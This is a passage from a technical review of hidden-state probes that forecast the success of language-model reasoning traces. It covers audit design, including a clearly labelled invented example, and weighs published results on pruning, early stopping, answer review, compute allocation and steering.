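In this example with invented numbers, a model makes 16 attempts at each of 200 test questions. The training traces have a median length of 8,000 tokens, so the midpoint is token 4,000, and 2,900 of the 3,200 test traces are still running there. Among these traces, 120 questions have both correct and incorrect attempts. The researcher decides in advance that the probe passes at a phase if the interval for its within-question AUC lies above 0.5 and the interval for its gain over the strongest comparator lies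 above zero.

| Invented results | Midpoint, pooled | Midpoint, within-question | End, pooled | End, within-question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe frozen at the midpoint | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Probe trained at the end | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Question-only difficulty | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Prefix length in tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Token log-probabilities | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
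| Text classifier frozen at the midpoint | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Text classifier refitted at each phase | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

At the midpoint, the frozen probe has a within-question AUC of 0.63, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.67. It beats the text classifier by 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10), so it passes. At the end, its within-question AUC is 0.44 (0.40 to 0.48), which is 0.25 below that of the refitted text classifier, so it fails. The AUC drops by 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) between the two phases, and the result is a reversal because the intervals for the two AUCs lie on opposite sides of 0.5.

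The pooled AUC barely reflects this reversal because well under 1% of the correct–incorrect pairs come from the same question. At 0.66, it suggests that the probe has weakened but is still useful. However, a system that used the endpoint score to choose among attempts at the same question would tend to do worse than random choice.

The same 2,900 traces appear at both phases, so traces dropping out can't explain the reversal. The probe trained at the end reaches 0.74 there, so the hidden states still contain information about which attempts succeed. At the midpoint, the same probe ranks attempts slightly backwards, as expected if the useful direction had changed. The frozen text classifier loses little accuracy, which suggests that the change is in the hidden states more than in the wording.

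This researcher could reasonably test the probe further at token 4,000 and use something else at the end. A separate comparison with policies that have the same budget is needed to determine whether the midpoint forecast saves enough computation to be worthwhile.

### Why a flipped score needs new data

Flipping the sign of the frozen probe at the endpoint would change its within-question AUC from 0.44 to 0.56. The flipped score would not count as a second success, because the researcher chose the flip based on the same results that would now support it.

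Choosing a score's sign after seeing the test results makes a useless score look predictive. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect traces and no signal, the AUC averages 0.50. If the researcher keeps whichever sign gives the higher AUC, the average rises to about 0.55. The chance that a 95% interval lies entirely above 0.5 also doubles, from about 2.5% to 5%. With three independent phases and a free choice of sign at each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

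If a score changes sign partway through the trace, the researcher must also choose the token at which it switches. Trying many switching points and keeping the best makes the result even more likely to be due to luck.

Testing on new questions solves both problems. The researcher treats the first results as a pilot, fixes the flip and the switching point, and tests the new rule once. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* did this for two scoring choices, which were made after looking at a pilot of 316 runs, and re-estimated the results on data generated afterward. In the invented audit, the flipped probe might well pass such a test and still not be worth using, because the refitted text classifier has an AUC of 0.69.

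### Sealed scoring

A researcher can prevent choices of this kind by fixing the complete analysis before seeing the test results. *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (Chachamovits, 2026) contains one example of doing this and one of departing from the plan. "Phase" in this title refers to angles between directions in the hidden states, not to stretches of a trace.

In the first study, each prompt gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct an official status for a project and could also repeat a conflicting, unverified one. The aim was to predict from the prompt's hidden states whether the model would give a status other than the official one. The baseline already included features of the prompt, measures of uncertainty, an ordinary hidden-state probe and other geometric features. Chachamovits trained everything, froze it and only then scored the test cases. The new features would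 advance only if they met three conditions:

- They raised the AUC by at least 0.05.
- The 99% interval for the gain excluded zero.
- A second, smaller model showed a gain in the same direction.

On 1,136 cases, the AUC rose from 0.7993 to 0.8002, a gain of 0.0009 (−0.0046 to 0.0069). The gain for the second model was 0.0002, so the features met only the third condition, which useless features would meet about half the time. This null result is informative because the interval rules out any gain close to the required 0.05.

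In the second study, Chachamovits planned to choose among 15 versions of the features on one set of data and test the winner once on another. Instead, he applied a new rule to the development data after earlier results had shown gains of only a few thousandths. No version met the rule, and the largest gain was 0.0003. He reports the analysis as retrospective. A pass would have been weak evidence, because anyone who has seen the results can write a rule to fit them.

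Sealing an analysis prevents choosing it by its result, but the analysis can still contain mistakes. Kirin's sealed code for comparing two models resampled the questions for each one and sorted both sets of results before subtracting them. Sorting matches high values with high values and low with low, which makes the difference look too stable. The sorted results gave an interval from 0.104 to 0.191, while the results in their original order gave one from 0.023 to 0.269. The subtraction in step 7 could go wrong in the same way.

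The plan also needs a category for unclear results. Kirin's plan classed the gain of 0.053 on the second set as unresolved, but its headline rule had only two possible outcomes and classed the same gain as "mostly difficulty".

### Established steps and proposed ones

Most of these steps are already common practice, including splitting and resampling by question, tuning on separate data, shuffling labels, and comparing probes with text or length baselines. Within-question AUC is less common in this field, although several recent studies report it. Kirin's tests across loops are a precedent for step 6, and researchers in other sciences have long frozen their analyses before scoring.

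No published study appears to have combined these steps to test for a reversal within reasoning traces. The following steps are therefore proposals: setting the midpoint from the training traces, keeping the same traces until the end, choosing the strongest comparator separately at each phase, freezing a text classifier alongside the probe, and requiring intervals on opposite sides of 0.5. The invented audit's passing rule is also only one reasonable choice. A researcher who needs a probe to rank answers across questions would replace within-question AUC with pooled AUC and require a gain over the strongest difficulty baseline.

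## Whether probes improve pruning, stopping and review decisions

Passing an audit shows that a probe ranks attempts better than its comparators. Whether a system benefits from acting on that ranking also depends on factors the AUC doesn't measure: where the threshold is set, how much computation the score takes, which paths the system abandons, and what else it could have done with the same computation.

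### Thresholds and running costs

Suppose finishing a path takes another 3,000 tokens, and a correct answer is worth 10,000 tokens to the user. The system should continue if the path's chance of success is above 0.3. If a probe's scores were half the true probabilities, its AUC would not change, but the system would drop every path with a true chance below 0.6.

A probe can rank answers well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested two probes on AIME problems, one trained on logic questions and the other on AIME itself. The probes ranked answers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but their expected calibration errors were 0.31 and 0.10. This error is the average gap between a probe's scores and the share of answers that are correct at those scores. The test set had only 30 problems, but with a difference that large, a threshold chosen on the logic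 questions would be badly wrong on AIME.

Computing the score usually adds little computation because the model produces the hidden states anyway. *Hidden States as Early Signals* reports that its scorer uses less than a millionth of the computation for each step. Methods that interrupt the model can add more time than their checks take. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, timed a method that drops paths whose text resembles that of another path. Its checks took only 0.38 seconds, but the interruptions also lengthened generation from 33.2 to 40.6 seconds.

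### What pruning has to beat

A system that prunes starts $N$ paths, scores each at a checkpoint and finishes only the best $k$. If the checkpoint comes a fraction $f$ of the way through an average path, and the kept paths are of average length, the total cost in complete paths is

$$\text{cost} = Nf + k(1-f)$$

A fair comparison uses the same amount of compute to finish paths without pruning any. In the survivor example, 100 of the 200 paths are correct, as are 60 of the 100 with high scores. If the system scores all 200 halfway through and finishes only the 100 high-scoring ones, it uses as much compute as 150 complete paths and gets 60 correct answers. Without a probe, 150 complete paths would give 75 correct answers.

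Pruning produces more correct answers for the same cost only if

$$\frac{q}{p} > 1 + f\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right)$$

where $p$ is the success rate of all paths and $q$ is the success rate of those the system keeps. Here $q/p$ is 1.2 and the right-hand side is 1.5. If the probe worked equally well a tenth of the way through, the right-hand side would be 1.1 and pruning would come out ahead.

Pruning helps a system that takes a majority vote if it raises the share of correct answers, even if it leaves fewer correct answers in total. A system that can check answers, for example by running a program's tests, needs only one correct answer, so it loses more when it drops good paths.

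If the signal reverses, keeping the high-scoring traces no longer even raises the share that succeed. In the same example, keeping only the high-scoring traces at the midpoint raised the success rate from 50% to 60%. Later, keeping only the 40 high-scoring traces that are still running lowers it from 40% to 25%.

If all the traces answer the same question and the system takes a vote, it should probably stop every trace still running. The 100 finished traces are 60% correct, and adding the 40 high-scoring ones would reduce that to 50%. The closest measured loss is the 22-point drop that He and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, with separately trained probes.

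### Four tests of pruning

Four studies have used hidden states to prune paths. Besides the study by Bi and colleagues, the new one in the table is *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025). The results are examples, all given as percentages of correct answers.

| Study | Paths kept | When | Comparator | Compute matched? | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | 8 of 64 | Token 2,048 | Average of all 64 paths, standing in for random pruning | Yes, for random pruning | 37.9 against 30.1 |
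| *Hidden States as Early Signals* | As many of 64 as fit in memory | Whenever memory is full | Majority vote over all 64; two other pruning methods | No | 88.3 against 86.7 for the vote |
| Vilas and colleagues | 1 of 5 | About token 2,000 | Majority vote over all five | No | 73.3 against 70.0 |
| Kirin | 2 of 6 | Token 80 | Random pruning; three or four finished answers | Yes for random pruning, roughly for three answers | 45.6 against 43.9 for the 95th percentile of random prunings |

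STOP, a method from Bi and colleagues, appends a few special tokens to each prefix. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, is active only while the model processes those tokens. A classifier then predicts success from the last hidden state. The model's original weights stay unchanged, but STOP does more than an ordinary probe because the adapter computes new information from the prefix.

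STOP was tested on four models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using four sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond. In all 20 combinations, the eight kept paths were more accurate on average than the full 64, by 2.0 to 15.3 percentage points. Random pruning was not tested, but its expected accuracy would equal the average of all 64. STOP must therefore rank attempts at the same question better than chance at token 2,048, because the system keeps eight paths for every question and so can't gain accuracy by identifying easy questions.

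The adapter seems to be essential. When they used a linear classifier without it, accuracy was 31.7% on AIME 2024 and 34.0% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.7% and 41.7% for the full method. Without pruning, the smallest model averages 30.1% and 33.1%. The linear classifier's gains of 1.6 and 0.9 points are small enough for a lucky random choice of eight paths to produce. This fits the earlier finding that linear probes on early hidden states barely rank attempts at the same question. (The full method reaches 37.9% and 48.4% in the main results, so the settings of this comparison probably differed.)

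Text alone contains part of the signal. Bi and colleagues retrained a 7B reward model that judges written mathematics, using the same labels as STOP. STOP did better in 15 of 16 combinations, by 2.7 points on average. Each set of competition problems is small, so single differences are noisy, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Because a different model wrote the paths, the reward model's lower accuracy doesn't show that the rest of the signal is missing from the text.

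Bi and colleagues report that pruning saves more than 70% of tokens in most combinations of model and benchmark, compared with finishing all 64 paths. For the smallest model on AIME 2024, a complete path averages about 12,200 tokens and the pruned run uses 204,300 tokens per question, enough for about 17 complete paths. Those 17 would contain about five correct answers on average, while the eight paths kept after pruning contain three. For the 20B model on GPQA-Diamond, whose paths average only 4,300 tokens, the pruned run uses as many tokens as 33 complete paths because the 64 prefixes account for most of them.

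Pruning at this setting therefore suits a system that votes, not one that can check answers. For voting, Bi and colleagues did compare methods at equal compute, by keeping half the paths, varying the number started and plotting accuracy against total tokens. STOP did better than unpruned voting on nearly all tasks. A method based on the model's own confidence was less reliable. With the smallest model, it beat unpruned voting on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. The largest gain they highlight, from 84% to nearly 90% for the 20B model on AIME 2025, amounts to about two of 30 questions.

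They also entered a mathematics competition that had 50 problems and allowed one GPU for five hours. A 120B model with tools scored 39 without pruning and 42 or 43 with it, depending on how many paths it started. Both versions had the same hardware and time, so the comparison is fair, but repeated runs could easily differ by a few problems.

STOP's training labels are prefix values, each estimated from 32 continuations. For the smallest model, generating about 744,000 continuations took 43 hours on eight H100 GPUs. If they had the average lengths for AIME and GPQA, they totaled roughly 7 billion tokens. Pruning would save that many tokens over about 12,000 AIME questions, compared with finishing all 64 paths for each question.

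Labeling each prefix with one continuation instead of 32 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 36.7% to 35.4% on AIME 2024 and from 41.7% to 40.8% on GPQA-Diamond. The compute used to label one prefix 32 times could instead label 32 prefixes once each, which might work even better. The comparison doesn't test this because both versions used the same prefixes.

**How many paths to keep.** In tests on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, the best share of paths to keep fell as the token budget or the prefix length grew. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, in which the number of paths started per path kept is proportional to the typical path length raised to the power −4.55. That exponent rests on only two benchmarks, with typical path lengths of about 8,650 and 12,000 tokens. For the benchmark with shorter paths, a prefix length of 2,048 tokens and a budget of 158,000 tokens, the formula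 gives a share of about one path in ten. If the paths were twice as long, it would give more than twice as many paths to keep as the system had started, which is impossible. The formula therefore summarizes the results on these two benchmarks but is not a guide for others.

Pruning can save time even when the score contributes little. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token of every path. With 64 long paths, these can fill the GPU's memory, and some paths then have to wait. The method in *Hidden States as Early Signals* drops the path with the lowest average score whenever the memory is full, so none has to wait.

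For an 8B model on a set of competition problems, unpruned paths spent 1,526 seconds waiting in a queue and 1,256 seconds generating text. Pruning reduced these times to 0 and 1,024 seconds. Eliminating the wait accounts for 87% of the time saved, and dropping random paths at the same moments would also have eliminated it. The main comparisons don't include that control.

The accuracy gains seem to come from weighting each path's vote by its score, not from pruning. On the same 64 complete paths, weighted voting beat majority voting in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. Both methods used the same compute, and the scores couldn't help just by tracking question difficulty, because all the paths in a vote answer the same question. Pruning saved time, but in the same six combinations accuracy was the same as with weighted voting on all the paths or up to 2.5 points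 lower.

Path length may explain part of the advantage of weighted voting. On one AIME question, incorrect paths averaged 42,500 tokens and correct ones 35,300, so a vote that gave shorter paths more weight would be a useful baseline.

In 13 of 15 comparisons, the hidden-state method was more accurate than DeepConf, which prunes by the model's confidence in its own tokens. The hidden-state method also used more tokens in 13 of the 15, so for most of these comparisons it is unclear which method is more accurate for the same number of tokens.

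Vilas and colleagues average the hidden states over each 500-token segment of a reasoning path. At 2,000 tokens, they use a classifier to choose which of five paths to keep, based on the distance between the first and latest averages and the total distance travelled from segment to segment. This was more accurate than a majority vote over all five paths in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and it used 61% fewer tokens on average.

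The comparison lacks a baseline that picks one of the five paths at random, which would have the accuracy of a single attempt. Voting usually improves on a single attempt, so a single selected path that beats the vote would indicate a strong signal. But the gains on AIME 2025 are one or two questions out of 30, and on GPQA-Diamond the changes range from one question lost to five gained out of 198. A system could also use the same amount of compute to finish about two paths and choose between them.

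**The looped model.** Kirin generated six complete answers to each of 180 hard logic puzzles and then replayed the pruning and selection decisions. The probe kept two answers based on their first 80 tokens and chose between them once they were complete. The chosen answer was correct for 45.6% of the puzzles, while 95% of random prunings with the same budget reached 43.9% or less. The early score therefore helped, even though its AUC was only 0.561.

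Finishing three answers and using the same probe to choose among them solved 40.6% of the puzzles. Pruning solved 5.0 points more (interval −2.2 to 12.2) but used slightly more tokens, 868 per puzzle compared with 814. It solved 3.3 points more (−3.9 to 10.0) than finishing four answers, which took 1,076 tokens. Both intervals include zero, so neither comparison settles whether pruning is worthwhile. A system with a reliable way to check answers would do better without pruning, because at least one of the first three answers was correct for 75.0% of the puzzles, compared with 63.9% for the two left after pruning.

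Another of his experiments shows how a result can mislead without a comparator. He split the model's computation into branches before the model had written anything and let a probe decide which ones to continue. On tasks outside the probe's training data, a best branch survived 96 of 99 decisions. But in 35 of the 48 tasks, every branch had the same outcome, so any rule would have kept a best branch on those tasks.

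### Choosing among finished answers

Probes can also be used to choose among completed answers. In one test, Kirin used a probe to pick one of four answers to each puzzle. On 39 puzzles with both correct and incorrect answers, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only surface features, such as length and whether the answer had a final line, picked correctly 35 times. Many of the incorrect answers never reached a conclusion, which can be detected without hidden states.

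Kirin then resampled until every puzzle had four answers with a readable conclusion. On 32 puzzles, the probe picked a correct answer 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, with 20.7 expected by chance. The probe's lead of 9 percentage points (−6 to 25) is too uncertain to show whether the hidden states help, so a larger test is needed. All the selectors chose from the same finished answers, so generating them took the same amount of compute.

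Vilas and colleagues instead generate answers one at a time and accept the first whose score passes a threshold. If none of five answers passes, they take a vote. Compared with always voting over five answers, this raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average and cut token use by 48%.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of generating fewer answers. With one 14B model on AIME 2025, the system accepted an answer after 1.22 attempts on average, so it accepted the first answer on at least 78% of questions. Its accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 56.7% for the vote, a difference of less than two questions out of 30. The accuracy of the first answer alone would show how much the score added.

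Vilas and colleagues included a length baseline that chooses the shortest of the five answers. On average, it was 1.4 points less accurate than voting, so the scores seem to reflect more than length. For Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, however, choosing the shortest answer was 10 points more accurate than voting, and the versions of their score gained 9.4 to 14.1 points. Length could account for much of the gain, at least in that case. One of the scores, the total distance travelled, also grows with length by construction.

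### Stopping once an answer seems settled

Early stopping requires detecting when the model already has the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MATH with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a probe to score each intermediate answer and stopping at the first one that passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and accuracy did not change.

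Both thresholds are points on a curve that Zhang and colleagues measured on the test problems. A live system would have to choose a threshold beforehand, and the calibration results suggest that that threshold would work poorly on a different kind of problem. The savings also exclude the computation that a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, used to find the intermediate answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared the probe with a rule that always stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers. At similar token use, accuracy was 87.4% with the probe and about 82.5% with the rule. The rule is a weak baseline because it treats every problem alike. A probe that only recognised easy problems could also beat it, by stopping early on those and letting the model continue on the rest.

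Two other baselines would be harder to beat. One would set the number of intermediate answers from an estimate of the problem's difficulty. The other would stop once the model had reached the same answer twice in a row, which requires no hidden states. If Datta and colleagues are right that models rarely change their answer late in a trace, this second rule could save many of the tokens that a probe would.

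### Sending answers for review

A reviewer can check only some of the answers, so the system has to decide which ones to accept without review. Kirin tested this on 614 answers to logic puzzles, scoring each answer from hidden states in the text before the final-answer line. When the system accepted the 70% with the highest scores, 92.6% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 88.4% for a score based only on surface features. The reviewer would check about 184 answers either way, but using hidden states would reduce the number of wrong answers accepted from about 50 to 32.

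The comparison is fair in the resources each method uses, but the baseline left out puzzle difficulty, which a review system may legitimately use. Kirin added the number of proof steps and the prompt length to the baseline, then measured how much hidden states still improved the AUC. The gain was 0.106 (0.054 to 0.165) on the 680 puzzles behind the review test, but only 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) on 599 new ones. The benefit for review might also shrink on new puzzles.

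If the system can generate several answers to each question, their agreement is a strong baseline for judging a probe. Kirin's baseline used four finished answers, their lengths and probabilities, how many of them agreed, and facts about the puzzle. Adding the 48-token probe changed the error rate of accepted answers, averaged over all possible review loads, by −0.0004 (−0.0014 to 0.0005).

The probe did add some information beyond agreement. Among answers that matched every other readable answer to the same puzzle, it separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.69 (0.60 to 0.77). But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so there were few errors left to catch. An early probe is more likely to help when a system can't generate four answers or has to decide before they are complete.

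### Dividing compute among questions

A system can also use a score to decide which questions should get more computation. The looped model suits this test because each extra loop takes about the same amount of compute. Kirin trained a probe on the prompt's hidden states to predict how many loops a puzzle needs, then compared the probe's choices with random assignments that kept the same number of puzzles at each depth, so that compute matched exactly.

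On 50 held-out puzzles, the probe did not beat the 95th percentile of the random assignments at any of 19 budgets for either model. The model's own mechanism for deciding when to stop looping beat that percentile once, by 88% to 86.1%. For Ouro-RLTT, most of the benefit comes from giving every puzzle a second loop, which raises the success rate from 38% to 84% and leaves little to gain from choosing which puzzles get more loops. That explanation fits Ouro-2.6B-Thinking less well, because its success rate rises more gradually, from 18% with one loop to 44%, 64% and 70% with two, three and four, and the probe did no better there.

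Allocation tripled the number of solved tasks in the agent replay by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, but the ranking used measured success rates. Kirin's probe, by contrast, had to estimate the need for loops from the prompt. Allocation can therefore help a lot, but these two results don't show that estimates from hidden states are good enough to achieve that benefit.

### Changing the model with the signal

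So far, the system has only chosen among texts the model would have written anyway. Steering tries to improve the text itself. A direction that predicts success is not enough on its own for this, because it may have no influence on how the attempt continues.

Kirin tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including a probe's weights, the difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and adapters trained for the purpose. None consistently raised the success rate on held-out tasks. One adapter had increased its reward during training, but on 12 new tasks with four answers each, the model got 23 of 48 answers right with the adapter, 22 with a random direction of the same size, and 21 without steering.

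These tests are too small to rule out a useful effect, and the pushes were weak. Kirin added them at the last token of the prompt, and their influence lasted only about 32 tokens. Most of the push directions also came from older probes rather than from the early probe that ranked attempts at the same puzzle.

He et al., by contrast, gained about 5 points on GSM8K by steering the model while it was writing. Their results may look better because of better directions and longer steering, or because of chance.

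Kirin also compared branching with ordinary sampling. He disturbed the hidden states partway through the computation and let each branch write its own answer. On four tasks, the branches included a correct answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for the same number of ordinary samples.

Finally, he trained an adapter to associate adding a fixed direction with correct answers and subtracting it with incorrect ones. On 90 new puzzles, adding the direction changed accuracy by 0.8 points (−3.6 to 5.0). The model scored 42.2% with the adapter and the direction, and 50.8% with neither.
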